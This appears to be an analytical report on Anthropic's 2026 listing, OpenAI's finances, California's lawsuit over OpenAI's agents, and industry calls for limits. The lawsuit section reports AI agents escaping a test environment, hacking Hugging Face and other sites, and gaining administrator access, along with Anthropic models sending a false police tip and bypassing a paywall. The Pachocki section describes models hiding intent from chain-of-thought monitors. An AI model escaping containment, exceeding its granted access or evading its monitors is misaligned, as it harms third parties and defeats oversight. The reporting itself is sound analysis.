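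Both measures are useful. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, so the adjusted loss is closer to the amount OpenAI has to raise from investors. But new shares reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company, which is a real cost to anyone buying in. That cost is higher at OpenAI, where share-based pay came to 26% of revenue, than at Anthropic, where it was probably about 6%. The Anthropic estimate is based on the roughly $1 billion of costs, other than the donation charge, that its adjusted profit excludes.

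Anthropic's history suggests that losses of this size need not last. Its operating loss in 2025 was more than 170% of its revenue, a worse margin than OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic reached a small profit by the second quarter of 2026 because its revenue grew much faster than its costs. OpenAI's revenue would need to outpace its costs in a similar way, but the company is starting from a larger loss in dollars, and its growth has only recently picked up.

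### Sales through cloud partners

The revenue figures also aren't directly comparable because, as Dina notes, Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners gross and OpenAI counts some of them net. This difference caused October's $20 billion discrepancy, which can be used to roughly convert the quarterly figures. Counting partners' revenue raised OpenAI's annualised figure by 36%, from about $50 billion to about $68 billion. The same increase would raise its third-quarter revenue from $10 billion to about $13.6 billion and reduce Anthropic's lead from 70% to about 25%. The true figures could be somewhat different, because partners' share of sales may have changed during the quarter.

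Anthropic's revenue can also be converted to OpenAI's method. Nearly half of it comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept as much as 30% of those sales, a figure used only for illustration, Anthropic's revenue by OpenAI's method would be around $14.5 billion. Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI by either method.

Counting the partner's share as revenue changes each company's margin but not its loss, because the same amount is added to costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion is 109% of its revenue without that share ($10 billion) and 80% of its revenue with it ($13.6 billion). Comparing OpenAI's margin of minus 109% with Anthropic's plus 15% therefore overstates the gap between them, though it remains very wide.

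### OpenAI's move towards business customers

Friar told investors in August that business customers were bringing in more of OpenAI's revenue than consumers did, according to a CNBC report cited in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026). Brockman's statement in early November that businesses supply most of OpenAI's revenue therefore confirmed what the company had already told investors.

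The shift came from fast growth in business sales, with no sign that consumer revenue fell. If businesses supplied 40% of OpenAI's revenue in March and 50% in the third quarter, monthly business revenue would have doubled from about $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion, while consumer revenue would have risen from $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. Sources told Mills in late September that business sales had more than doubled since July. That seems too fast to fit the other figures. The claim was reported alongside the $70 billion total that included partners' revenue, so it may include partners' sales too.

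Anthropic remains well ahead with business customers. If businesses still supply about 80% of its revenue, it earned around $13.6 billion from them in the third quarter. OpenAI earned somewhat more than $5 billion by its own method of counting. But OpenAI is now selling at low prices to the buyers Anthropic depends on. Programming tools are Anthropic's biggest source of growth. As Forlini notes, The Information reported in October that software engineers were increasingly using OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts.

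This competition links the two companies' results independently of the listing. OpenAI's recovery and Anthropic's slower quarter may both be partly due to some customers moving their spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. The price cuts and new models that could have caused this shift came before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

### Anthropic's slower growth

Anthropic warned investors in the S-1 that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at its recent rate, adding that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Such warnings are standard in prospectuses, but Anthropic's accounts also show a slowdown. A fast-growing company's percentage growth nearly always falls as its revenue gets larger. Anthropic's growth fell in dollars too, from about $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

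Lower prices explain only a little of this. Anthropic says cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen by 52% instead of 47%, which is still far below 144%. The calculation may understate the price pressure because it leaves out customers who went to a cheaper competitor, but it also leaves out any extra usage that the lower prices attracted.

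Mowshowitz thinks the products were the main problem. He says users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, its Fable model had awkward data-retention rules, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions a claim that businesses use less AI over the summer. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Anthropic bought a lot of short-term compute, which fits with that optimism, because a company seldom pays extra for capacity when it expects demand to weaken. However, some of the capacity will have gone into training new models, and how much is not clear from the filing.

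Investors reacted moderately to the slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied that Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when the third-quarter revenue figure came out. He thinks the fall was small because people already knew that Anthropic's models had been through a weak period. The amended filing did not show whether that period had ended, because Anthropic had not yet filled in its annualised revenue for October.

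### The case for OpenAI

The analysts and investors Forlini interviewed after the S-1 appeared saw two possible advantages for OpenAI. One was that its growth was speeding up while Anthropic's was slowing down. OpenAI's results, released two weeks after her 28 October article, supported this point. Anthropic had grown eight times as fast as OpenAI in the second quarter, but the two companies grew at almost the same rate in the third.

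When both companies grow at the same rate, the larger one's lead in dollars still widens. Anthropic's revenue was $4.9 billion above OpenAI's in the second quarter and $7 billion above it in the third. To catch up, OpenAI would have to grow considerably faster than Anthropic for several quarters, and one good quarter is weak evidence that it will. Part of OpenAI's improvement also came from price cuts, which Anthropic has begun to match.

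The other advantage was OpenAI's consumer business. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital pointed to OpenAI's strong consumer brand, and Jonathan Tower of the venture firm Catapult said the brand could lead to higher margins. The consumer business also gives OpenAI income that Anthropic mostly lacks. If businesses push down the price of AI models by making suppliers compete, OpenAI will still have tens of millions of individual subscribers, who are less likely to compare prices every month.

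The argument about margins is weaker. In March OpenAI was bearing the cost of about 17 free ChatGPT users for every subscriber. Advertising is supposed to earn income from those free users, and OpenAI said in October that 100,000 advertisers had signed up, which is a quick start. But the $1 billion a year that OpenAI said in August it expected from advertising is about 2% of its annualised revenue and less than a tenth of its third-quarter loss. Advertising would have to grow many times larger to make much difference to the accounts.

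Tower worried that investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic were mistaking the importance of AI for the profitability of the companies that make it. He thought the technology could change the world and still produce enormous investment losses, and he was not recommending OpenAI over Anthropic.

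## 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court six days after the company gave investors its third-quarter figures and three days before Anthropic's shares began trading. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

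The known damage to Hugging Face was limited. The company said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's case is mostly about how OpenAI ran its tests, what it told the public about them, and how often similar incidents had happened.

### The allegations

California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, yet deliberately trained and tested them without the safeguards used in its released products. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

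Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks from its models, calls for continuous monitoring. He alleges that OpenAI never put this monitoring in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint.

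OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) names other affected organisations, including the code repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites and, in one case, gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems.

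The total of 80 is hard to interpret because a single agent reaching a website it should not have reached and a swarm attacking a company for two days could each count as one loss of control. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information on all the incidents it knew about, so the state may not be able to tell the serious ones from the trivial ones either. The gap between 80 and 27 suggests that the public had an incomplete picture, though OpenAI may have left out mainly minor cases.

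Lastly, Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. His office served the company with a subpoena on 30 September. He says OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. OpenAI can't have withheld everything, since the figure of 80 came from the company. A thin early response is weak evidence of obstruction, because companies often negotiate for months over what a subpoena covers, and Bonta sued after 47 days.

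### The two legal theories

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, whether or not they harm a competitor. The state can argue that OpenAI deceived people about the safety of its tests, and that testing dangerous models without proper oversight was itself unfair or unlawful.

A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share, such as the right to use a road or have clean water. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

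The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. A court can compare OpenAI's assurances with its records, and OpenAI will struggle to show that it was watching closely when it heard about a two-day attack from the victim. It could still argue that it had only described its approach in general terms and promised nothing specific. To prove nuisance, California has to connect break-ins at particular organisations to a danger shared by the wider public. Much of that danger lies in what future agents might do, and OpenAI can say that it has since improved its safeguards.

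### What California wants

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. He also wants restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the practices he is challenging. He seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. The named defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it.

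The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. If it instead counted the people who had received misleading assurances, the penalties for a million violations would total $5 billion.

Having to surrender profits may be a smaller threat, because OpenAI spends more than twice its revenue and has no overall profit. The state could still try to identify profits from a particular product.

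An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost more than either. New models helped OpenAI's growth pick up over the summer, and stricter testing could delay later ones. The company has already accepted some delay for safety. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 25 September it announced a pause in training its most capable models, which ended on 1 October. OpenAI chose when to end that pause, but a judge might make that decision under a court order.

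### Whether the suit singles out OpenAI

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that California seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that all the leading AI laboratories have recognised. He said OpenAI took the problem seriously and had made an extensive effort to understand and address it (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

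In a statement to CNBC, quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the organisations its agents had affected. It also said it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems and created a framework for finding and disclosing further incidents. Xinhua adds that OpenAI was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and monitoring them more closely. These are substantial steps, but OpenAI took them after the attack, and they don't show whether its earlier assurances were true.

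Other developers have similar problems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by a group of nonprofits, cites October press reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and that Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. OpenAI could use this testimony to argue that its methods were normal for the industry, though that would not show they were adequate.

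The two Anthropic incidents appear much smaller than an attack on another company by hundreds of agents. Neither shows whether Google or Meta has had comparable failures.

No state appears to have sued Anthropic over either incident. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that Bonta's suit seems to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face attack, so there is little to compare it with. Timing could also explain the difference. Bonta sued OpenAI more than two months after opening an investigation, and reporters revealed the Anthropic incidents only a few weeks before he filed.

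Bonta also had a particular reason to look at OpenAI, because in 2025 he helped approve its corporate restructuring and signed a binding agreement that required safety commitments from the company. One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. His office was still monitoring the rest of the industry, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

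OpenAI is therefore right that other companies have this kind of problem and that California has sued only OpenAI over it. But its reply is much weaker against the claims that it misled the public and withheld information from investigators, because those concern its own conduct, whatever other laboratories' agents have done.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before Bonta filed, four nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. They say the companies' work endangers public health and interferes with the use of property such as computers, and that dealing with the harm has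 forced the nonprofits to divert money and staff from other projects.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to treat five practices as unlawful, including building AI systems that improve themselves and developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match humans at most intellectual work). None of the companies had filed a response by 13 November.

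A judge seems far less likely to halt most of an industry than to order one company to test its models more safely. The nonprofits' suit also does less to change competition, because an order covering all five companies would stop Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, while California's suit burdens only OpenAI.

Anthropic's plans to list contributed in a small way to the nonprofits' case. On 10 November the company amended its S-1 to warn that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry could cover. Two days later, the nonprofits quoted this warning in a complaint that also names OpenAI. The listing is unlikely to have prompted them to sue, since they also quote warnings from AI executives going back to 2014. But plaintiffs can use the risk warnings in an S-1 against both the company that wrote them and its competitors.

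### The timing of California's suit

None of the coverage of California's suit links its timing to Anthropic's listing. On 22 November, three days after the listing, Bonta wrote in his weekly newsletter that he had sued because OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the newsletter and does not report any reference in it to Anthropic's shares.

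The order of events gives a simpler explanation. The attack happened in July, Bonta announced his investigation in September, and the subpoena dispute followed in October. Boone reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI research published about a month after an October disclosure, so the state's lawyers were probably still adding material shortly before they filed. Their case would have been ready in November whether or not Anthropic was about to list.

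### An open lawsuit and OpenAI's listing

OpenAI was already aiming to list in 2027 when California sued, so the suit cannot explain the original delay. It could still make the listing harder.

An S-1 has to describe any lawsuit that matters to investors, including the court, the parties, the alleged facts and what the plaintiff wants. OpenAI submitted its confidential draft on 8 June, before the Hugging Face attack, and will have to update it. It must also decide how much to disclose about the 80 incidents. Disclosing too little could expose it to shareholder claims if more serious cases emerge later, but California could use a fuller account as evidence. Its disclosures to investors also have to match what it has told Bonta's office.

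OpenAI would also have to reflect the suit in its accounts. Under US accounting rules, a company records an expense for a lawsuit once a loss is probable and the amount can be reasonably estimated. If a significant loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it and gives an estimate where it can. OpenAI could hardly estimate its loss at this stage, because nobody knows how the court would count violations or what changes it might order.

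Investors can allow for that uncertainty by offering less for the shares. At OpenAI's latest private valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 1% discount is $12.5 billion, as much as the penalties for 2.5 million violations by both defendants. That discount would be reasonable if, for example, investors saw a one-in-ten chance that a court order would slow new models enough to make OpenAI worth 10% less. The suit could therefore lower the share price at a listing even if OpenAI eventually wins.

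There is no sign yet of such a discount. OpenAI and its investors had agreed on a valuation of $1.25 trillion by 22 October, when the investigation was public but California had not yet sued. No later funding price is available to show how the suit affected investors' view of the company.

Companies can go public while they are being sued. Anthropic did so a week after the nonprofits sued it, although they wanted a halt to its work rather than penalties. OpenAI submitted its draft S-1 a week after Florida sued it and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm that they say ChatGPT caused to children and adults.

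California's suit challenges how OpenAI develops its models, whereas the earlier ChatGPT cases concern a product already on sale, which OpenAI can alter while it develops the next one. OpenAI may want to settle before it lists so that investors know what the suit will cost. Its 2027 target for listing would then give Bonta some leverage over the terms.

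## 19 November to early December 2026: Anthropic's listing and its share price

Anthropic set its offer price on 18 November, two days after California sued OpenAI, and its shares began trading the next day. The company had first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand allowed it to sell 980 million at $83, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

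The sale raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest for about $2 billion. Anthropic also raised $26 billion in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (2026). The $107 billion that Pejic describes as fresh capital therefore includes about $2 billion that went to the selling shareholders, so Anthropic received about $105 billion before fees. Later changes in the share price do not affect that amount.

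Anthropic's $105 billion is seven times the $15 billion that OpenAI had reportedly raised in its latest private round by the week before. It would cover about a year and a half of compute at the rate Anthropic has committed to pay over the next twelve months. Anthropic has little need to raise more from private investors soon, so OpenAI may face less competition for their money in 2027, although some of those investors have just spent part of their money on Anthropic.

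### What the share price says about Anthropic's value

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, above the $1.26 trillion to $1.40 trillion implied by its original price range. That was well below the $2 trillion some investors had once expected, but in line with their lowered estimates of early November.

These conversions depend on the number of shares. The Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the company's value at the offer price, the opening price and the first day's closing price. Dividing each value by its price gives about 18 billion shares.

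Other reports imply fewer shares. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) puts Anthropic's market value at $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04, which implies about 13 billion shares. The larger count is probably fully diluted, meaning that it includes shares the company has promised, for example to employees, but not yet issued. The difference between the counts explains why Faisal could report that Anthropic's value dipped below $1 trillion on 24 November, at a price that makes it worth $1.36 trillion on the larger count.

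Private valuations normally use the fully diluted share count, so the 18 billion figure is better for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. The smaller count is better for comparing Anthropic with established listed companies such as Meta, which MarketWatch valued at $1.63 trillion on the same day.

The table uses 18 billion shares throughout. The low on 25 November and the close on 30 November come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports.

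| Date | Share price | Compared with offer price | Implied company value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | – | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | $1.75 trillion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | −1% | $1.47 trillion |
| 25 November, lowest price | $73.85 | −11% | $1.33 trillion |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | +11% | $1.65 trillion |
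| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | +46% | $2.18 trillion |

The shares sold in the IPO are only about 5% of the company. When so few shares are available to trade, fairly modest buying or selling can move the price a long way, which also changes the value put on the other 95%. Up to 303 million more securities, almost a third of the number sold in the IPO, may become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

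### Why the shares fell below $83

Anthropic's shares lost most of their first-day gain within two trading days. They missed a rally in other AI shares on Monday 23 November, and the next day they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91. Faisal reports that among companies worth at least $75 billion on their first day of trading, only Facebook, in 2012, had fallen below its offer price sooner. But Anthropic closed below $83 only on 24 and 25 November.

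The wider market explains part of Anthropic's slump. AI shares were already falling before the listing, and Nvidia had just removed its chief executive, Jensen Huang. His return did not stop the selling. In *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, Tangermann (2026) blames the slump on the upheaval at Nvidia and on weakness across the industry.

That does not explain why Anthropic missed Monday's rally. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) quotes the technology analyst Dan Ives as saying that "Anthropic remains bumpy as investors add risk to other names", which suggests that some money was moving from Anthropic into other AI companies. The article adds that the cause of Tuesday's fall was not immediately clear. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) quotes another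 analyst, who called the fall "the real price discovery". On that view, the opening price of $111.50 was the anomaly, and investors were now working out what the company was worth.

Faisal also reports heavy selling by Anthropic's founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he says sold more than 3.37 million shares for over $280 million the day after the debut. That is about $83 a share, below the market price at the time. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, explains that Amodei and his sister Daniela sold their shares to the underwriters, the banks that ran the IPO, at the offer price. These sales were part of the IPO, so they are not evidence that the founders lost confidence once trading began.

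### Why they recovered

Anthropic's share price rose 48% from the close on 24 November to the close on 3 December. Pejic attributes the rise to the company's inclusion in an MSCI share index and news of its results in cryptography.

Many investment funds copy MSCI's indexes and have to buy shares in any company that joins them. MSCI added Anthropic to its large-cap index on 1 December, so the funds needed to buy at around the close of trading on 30 November, when the shares rose 15.9%. 东方财富网's *MSCI将于12月1日把Anthropic纳入大盘股指数* (2026) had already reported the inclusion on 20 November, before the shares fell below $83. The funds' buying may still have pushed up the price, particularly with so few shares available.

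Also on 30 November, after days of rumours, Reuters reported that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It is therefore impossible to say how much of that day's rise in the share price came from this news and how much from index funds.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the new attack from Anthropic's models and found that it does not break the current US encryption standards, contrary to Pejic's suggestion that the models might have broken some. The shares rose another 14% between 30 November and 3 December, so investors do not seem to have minded. By then the MSCI funds should also have done most of their buying.

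中财网 lists other possible reasons, including a new AI safety framework from Amodei, bargain hunting after the fall, and "buy" ratings from several brokers, with price targets as high as $135. At least two of those brokers, Canaccord and Wedbush, were already positive about the shares on 24 November, so their optimism had not prevented the slump.

Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Nasdaq announced this after trading closed on 3 December, too late to have caused the rise to $121.04. Investors could have anticipated it, because SpaceX had joined quickly under the same fast-track rules. Funds that follow the index may buy about $6 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026).

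### Whether the recovery helped other AI companies

Little of this shows greater demand for AI shares in general. A fund that copies an index has to buy Anthropic, whatever its managers think of the industry, and it cannot buy OpenAI. It usually raises the money by selling a little of everything else it holds. The funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 hold more than $800 billion, so a $6 billion purchase would take less than 1% from their other holdings, which include Anthropic's listed rivals. The cryptography results were Anthropic's own work and gave investors no particular reason to pay more for another developer's shares. Of the reasons listed, only bargain hunting could apply equally to other AI companies whose shares had fallen.

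Prices on individual days support this reading. When Anthropic gained 15.9% on 30 November, the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% and the S&P 500 rose 0.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Chip shares rose too, but the general market accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's gain. On the morning of 2 December, Anthropic was up 5.7%, while the chipmaker AMD was up 2.5% and Nvidia was down 1.4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). Some cybersecurity shares rose on 3 December, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) connects that day's trading with the industry's move to post-quantum encryption, which would have affected those companies even if Anthropic had stayed private.

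### SoftBank

Reporters linked SoftBank's losses to Anthropic's debut more often than those of any other listed company. SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and owned about 13% of it. On 20 November, the day after the listing, SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% in their worst day since 2024, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024* (2026). Its founder, Masayoshi Son, had said days earlier that he regretted not investing in Anthropic. The shares fell another 15% on 25 November, to 2,692 yen, about 24% below their price before the listing.

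The Thai news service RYT9 (2026) attributes the fall on 20 November to worry that SoftBank had concentrated its money in OpenAI. This is plausible, since investors could now buy shares in OpenAI's closest rival directly. But EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026) describes a broad decline in Asian technology shares that followed losses on Wall Street. According to Techkoll's *Anthropics börsdebut hejdade inte AI-nedgången, SoftBank föll 15 procent* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, the Financial Times said that Anthropic's IPO had failed to stem a sell-off in AI shares, which would mean the sell-off was already under way.

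SoftBank's 15% fall on 25 November is easier to assess because Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026) gives figures for other companies. The chip companies Kioxia and Tokyo Electron each fell by 14%, SK Hynix by 11% and Samsung Electronics by 9.8%. SoftBank therefore fell only one to five percentage points more than companies whose value does not rest on a large stake in OpenAI. Even that difference may not be due to Anthropic, because shares in Arm, SoftBank's chip-design business, had dropped overnight. Dow Jones mentions both Arm and Anthropic's "wobbly listing" as background.

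The supposed effect also lacks a consistent direction. SoftBank's shares fell on 20 November, after Anthropic had closed 17% above its offer price, and again on 25 November, after Anthropic had dropped below that price. A strong debut could have made OpenAI look like the wrong bet, and a weak one could have made all AI companies look overpriced, but an explanation that fits a fall in SoftBank's shares whether Anthropic's rise or fall is hard to test.

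SoftBank's shares have fallen sharply for other reasons this year. They plunged in September amid calls to slow AI development, according to Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026). Their fall in June is much clearer evidence of a link with OpenAI, because it came when OpenAI's own listing looked likely to be delayed.

A weaker SoftBank could still become a problem for OpenAI. SoftBank has been borrowing to pay for its OpenAI shares, and lenders are likely to be more cautious when a borrower's shares are falling. Earlier in November, SoftBank signalled that it would slow its AI investments, after losing $7.1 billion in a quarter that ended before Anthropic listed.

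### Other companies, private shares and hiring

No report from these two weeks appears to attribute a move in Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet shares to the listing. Amazon and Alphabet both own part of Anthropic, and its rise in value from $1.47 trillion to $2.18 trillion added about $7 billion to every 1% they hold. Their own market values often change by more than that in a day, so an effect of this size would be hard to detect.

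The price at which existing holders privately sell OpenAI shares would be the most direct measure of the listing's effect on the company. In July such trades valued OpenAI at $908 billion and Anthropic at $1.2 trillion, according to Dina's *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (2026), although almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares then. No comparable figure for OpenAI seems to have been published since the listing, so its latest known valuation is the $1.25 trillion that investors agreed to in October.

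Anthropic's shares give only a rough idea of how OpenAI's price might have changed. At its lowest point on 25 November, Anthropic was worth about 5% more than OpenAI's latest private valuation, including the new money. By the sixth trading day, counting the 25th, it was worth 72% more. No sensible investor would have revalued OpenAI by that much so quickly, and Dow Jones notes that OpenAI's valuation responds more to longer trends in technology shares than to daily changes.

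Listed shares may eventually help Anthropic recruit from its rivals, but two weeks is too short to tell. Fortune reported on 1 December that Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. That tactic would work just as well for a private company, and no reported figures show staff leaving OpenAI because of the listing.

No AI company is reported to have changed its listing plans in response to Anthropic's share price. TechCrunch warned on 24 November that a slump lasting weeks could hurt private start-ups, but the shares were back above $83 by the close two trading sessions later. OpenAI still planned to list in 2027, as it had since August.

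## 22 November 2026: OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta's AI chief call for limits

On Sunday 22 November, when Anthropic's shares had been trading for two days, senior figures at two of its rivals warned about the pace of AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the leading developers to agree on limits for their most capable models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Both companies would gain if Anthropic slowed down, which raises the question of whether its listing prompted the warnings.

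### Pachocki's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). He published OpenAI's scores as a first step, and said the decision had taken some consideration because the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

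*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki predicts that models somewhat better than today's will have "further transformative capabilities", although he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current methods of checking for dangerous behaviour to work less well on these models. He wants developers to agree, before anyone uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to look for flaws in each other's safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that a model is safe.

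He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying below a limit until they reached a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They could then move to the next limit, which would have its own goal.

Pachocki's example of a goal is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there.

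He says this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. One replacement OpenAI is working on would combine the written reasoning with signals from inside the network.

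Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Pachocki expects the new capabilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, but he has not proposed that range as the limit. Three of his OpenAI colleagues quickly replied to critics that the company was not making a specific proposal.

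Altman called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. He hoped the field could agree on common limits, and linked this to the White House Accords, under which he said AI developers had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. His comments strongly support the principle, but they don't commit OpenAI to a number either. At an earlier conference, Altman had said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

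### His September essay

Pachocki had made most of the argument on 6 September, more than ten weeks before Anthropic listed. In *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment here means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a common set of safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

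Pachocki worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly do the research that produces better AI systems. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected that progress could continue to that point. He also wrote that the agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face had followed a rule against manipulating people but had still done other things that were clearly outside their task.

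In the essay, Pachocki also wrote that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them for defence, for instance to secure computer systems against attacks by other AIs. He acknowledged that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think that greatly accelerating this research was right for the field as a whole.

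That explains why Pachocki wants a shared limit. A developer that stops alone may fall behind one that continues, while an agreement would let everyone stop together. The obvious objection is that OpenAI was asking the industry to slow down while working on the technology that worried its chief scientist most. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own "as needed", but OpenAI would decide when that was necessary.

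Many people in the industry held similar views by the summer. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed it, including Pachocki, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta.

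### How perplexity works

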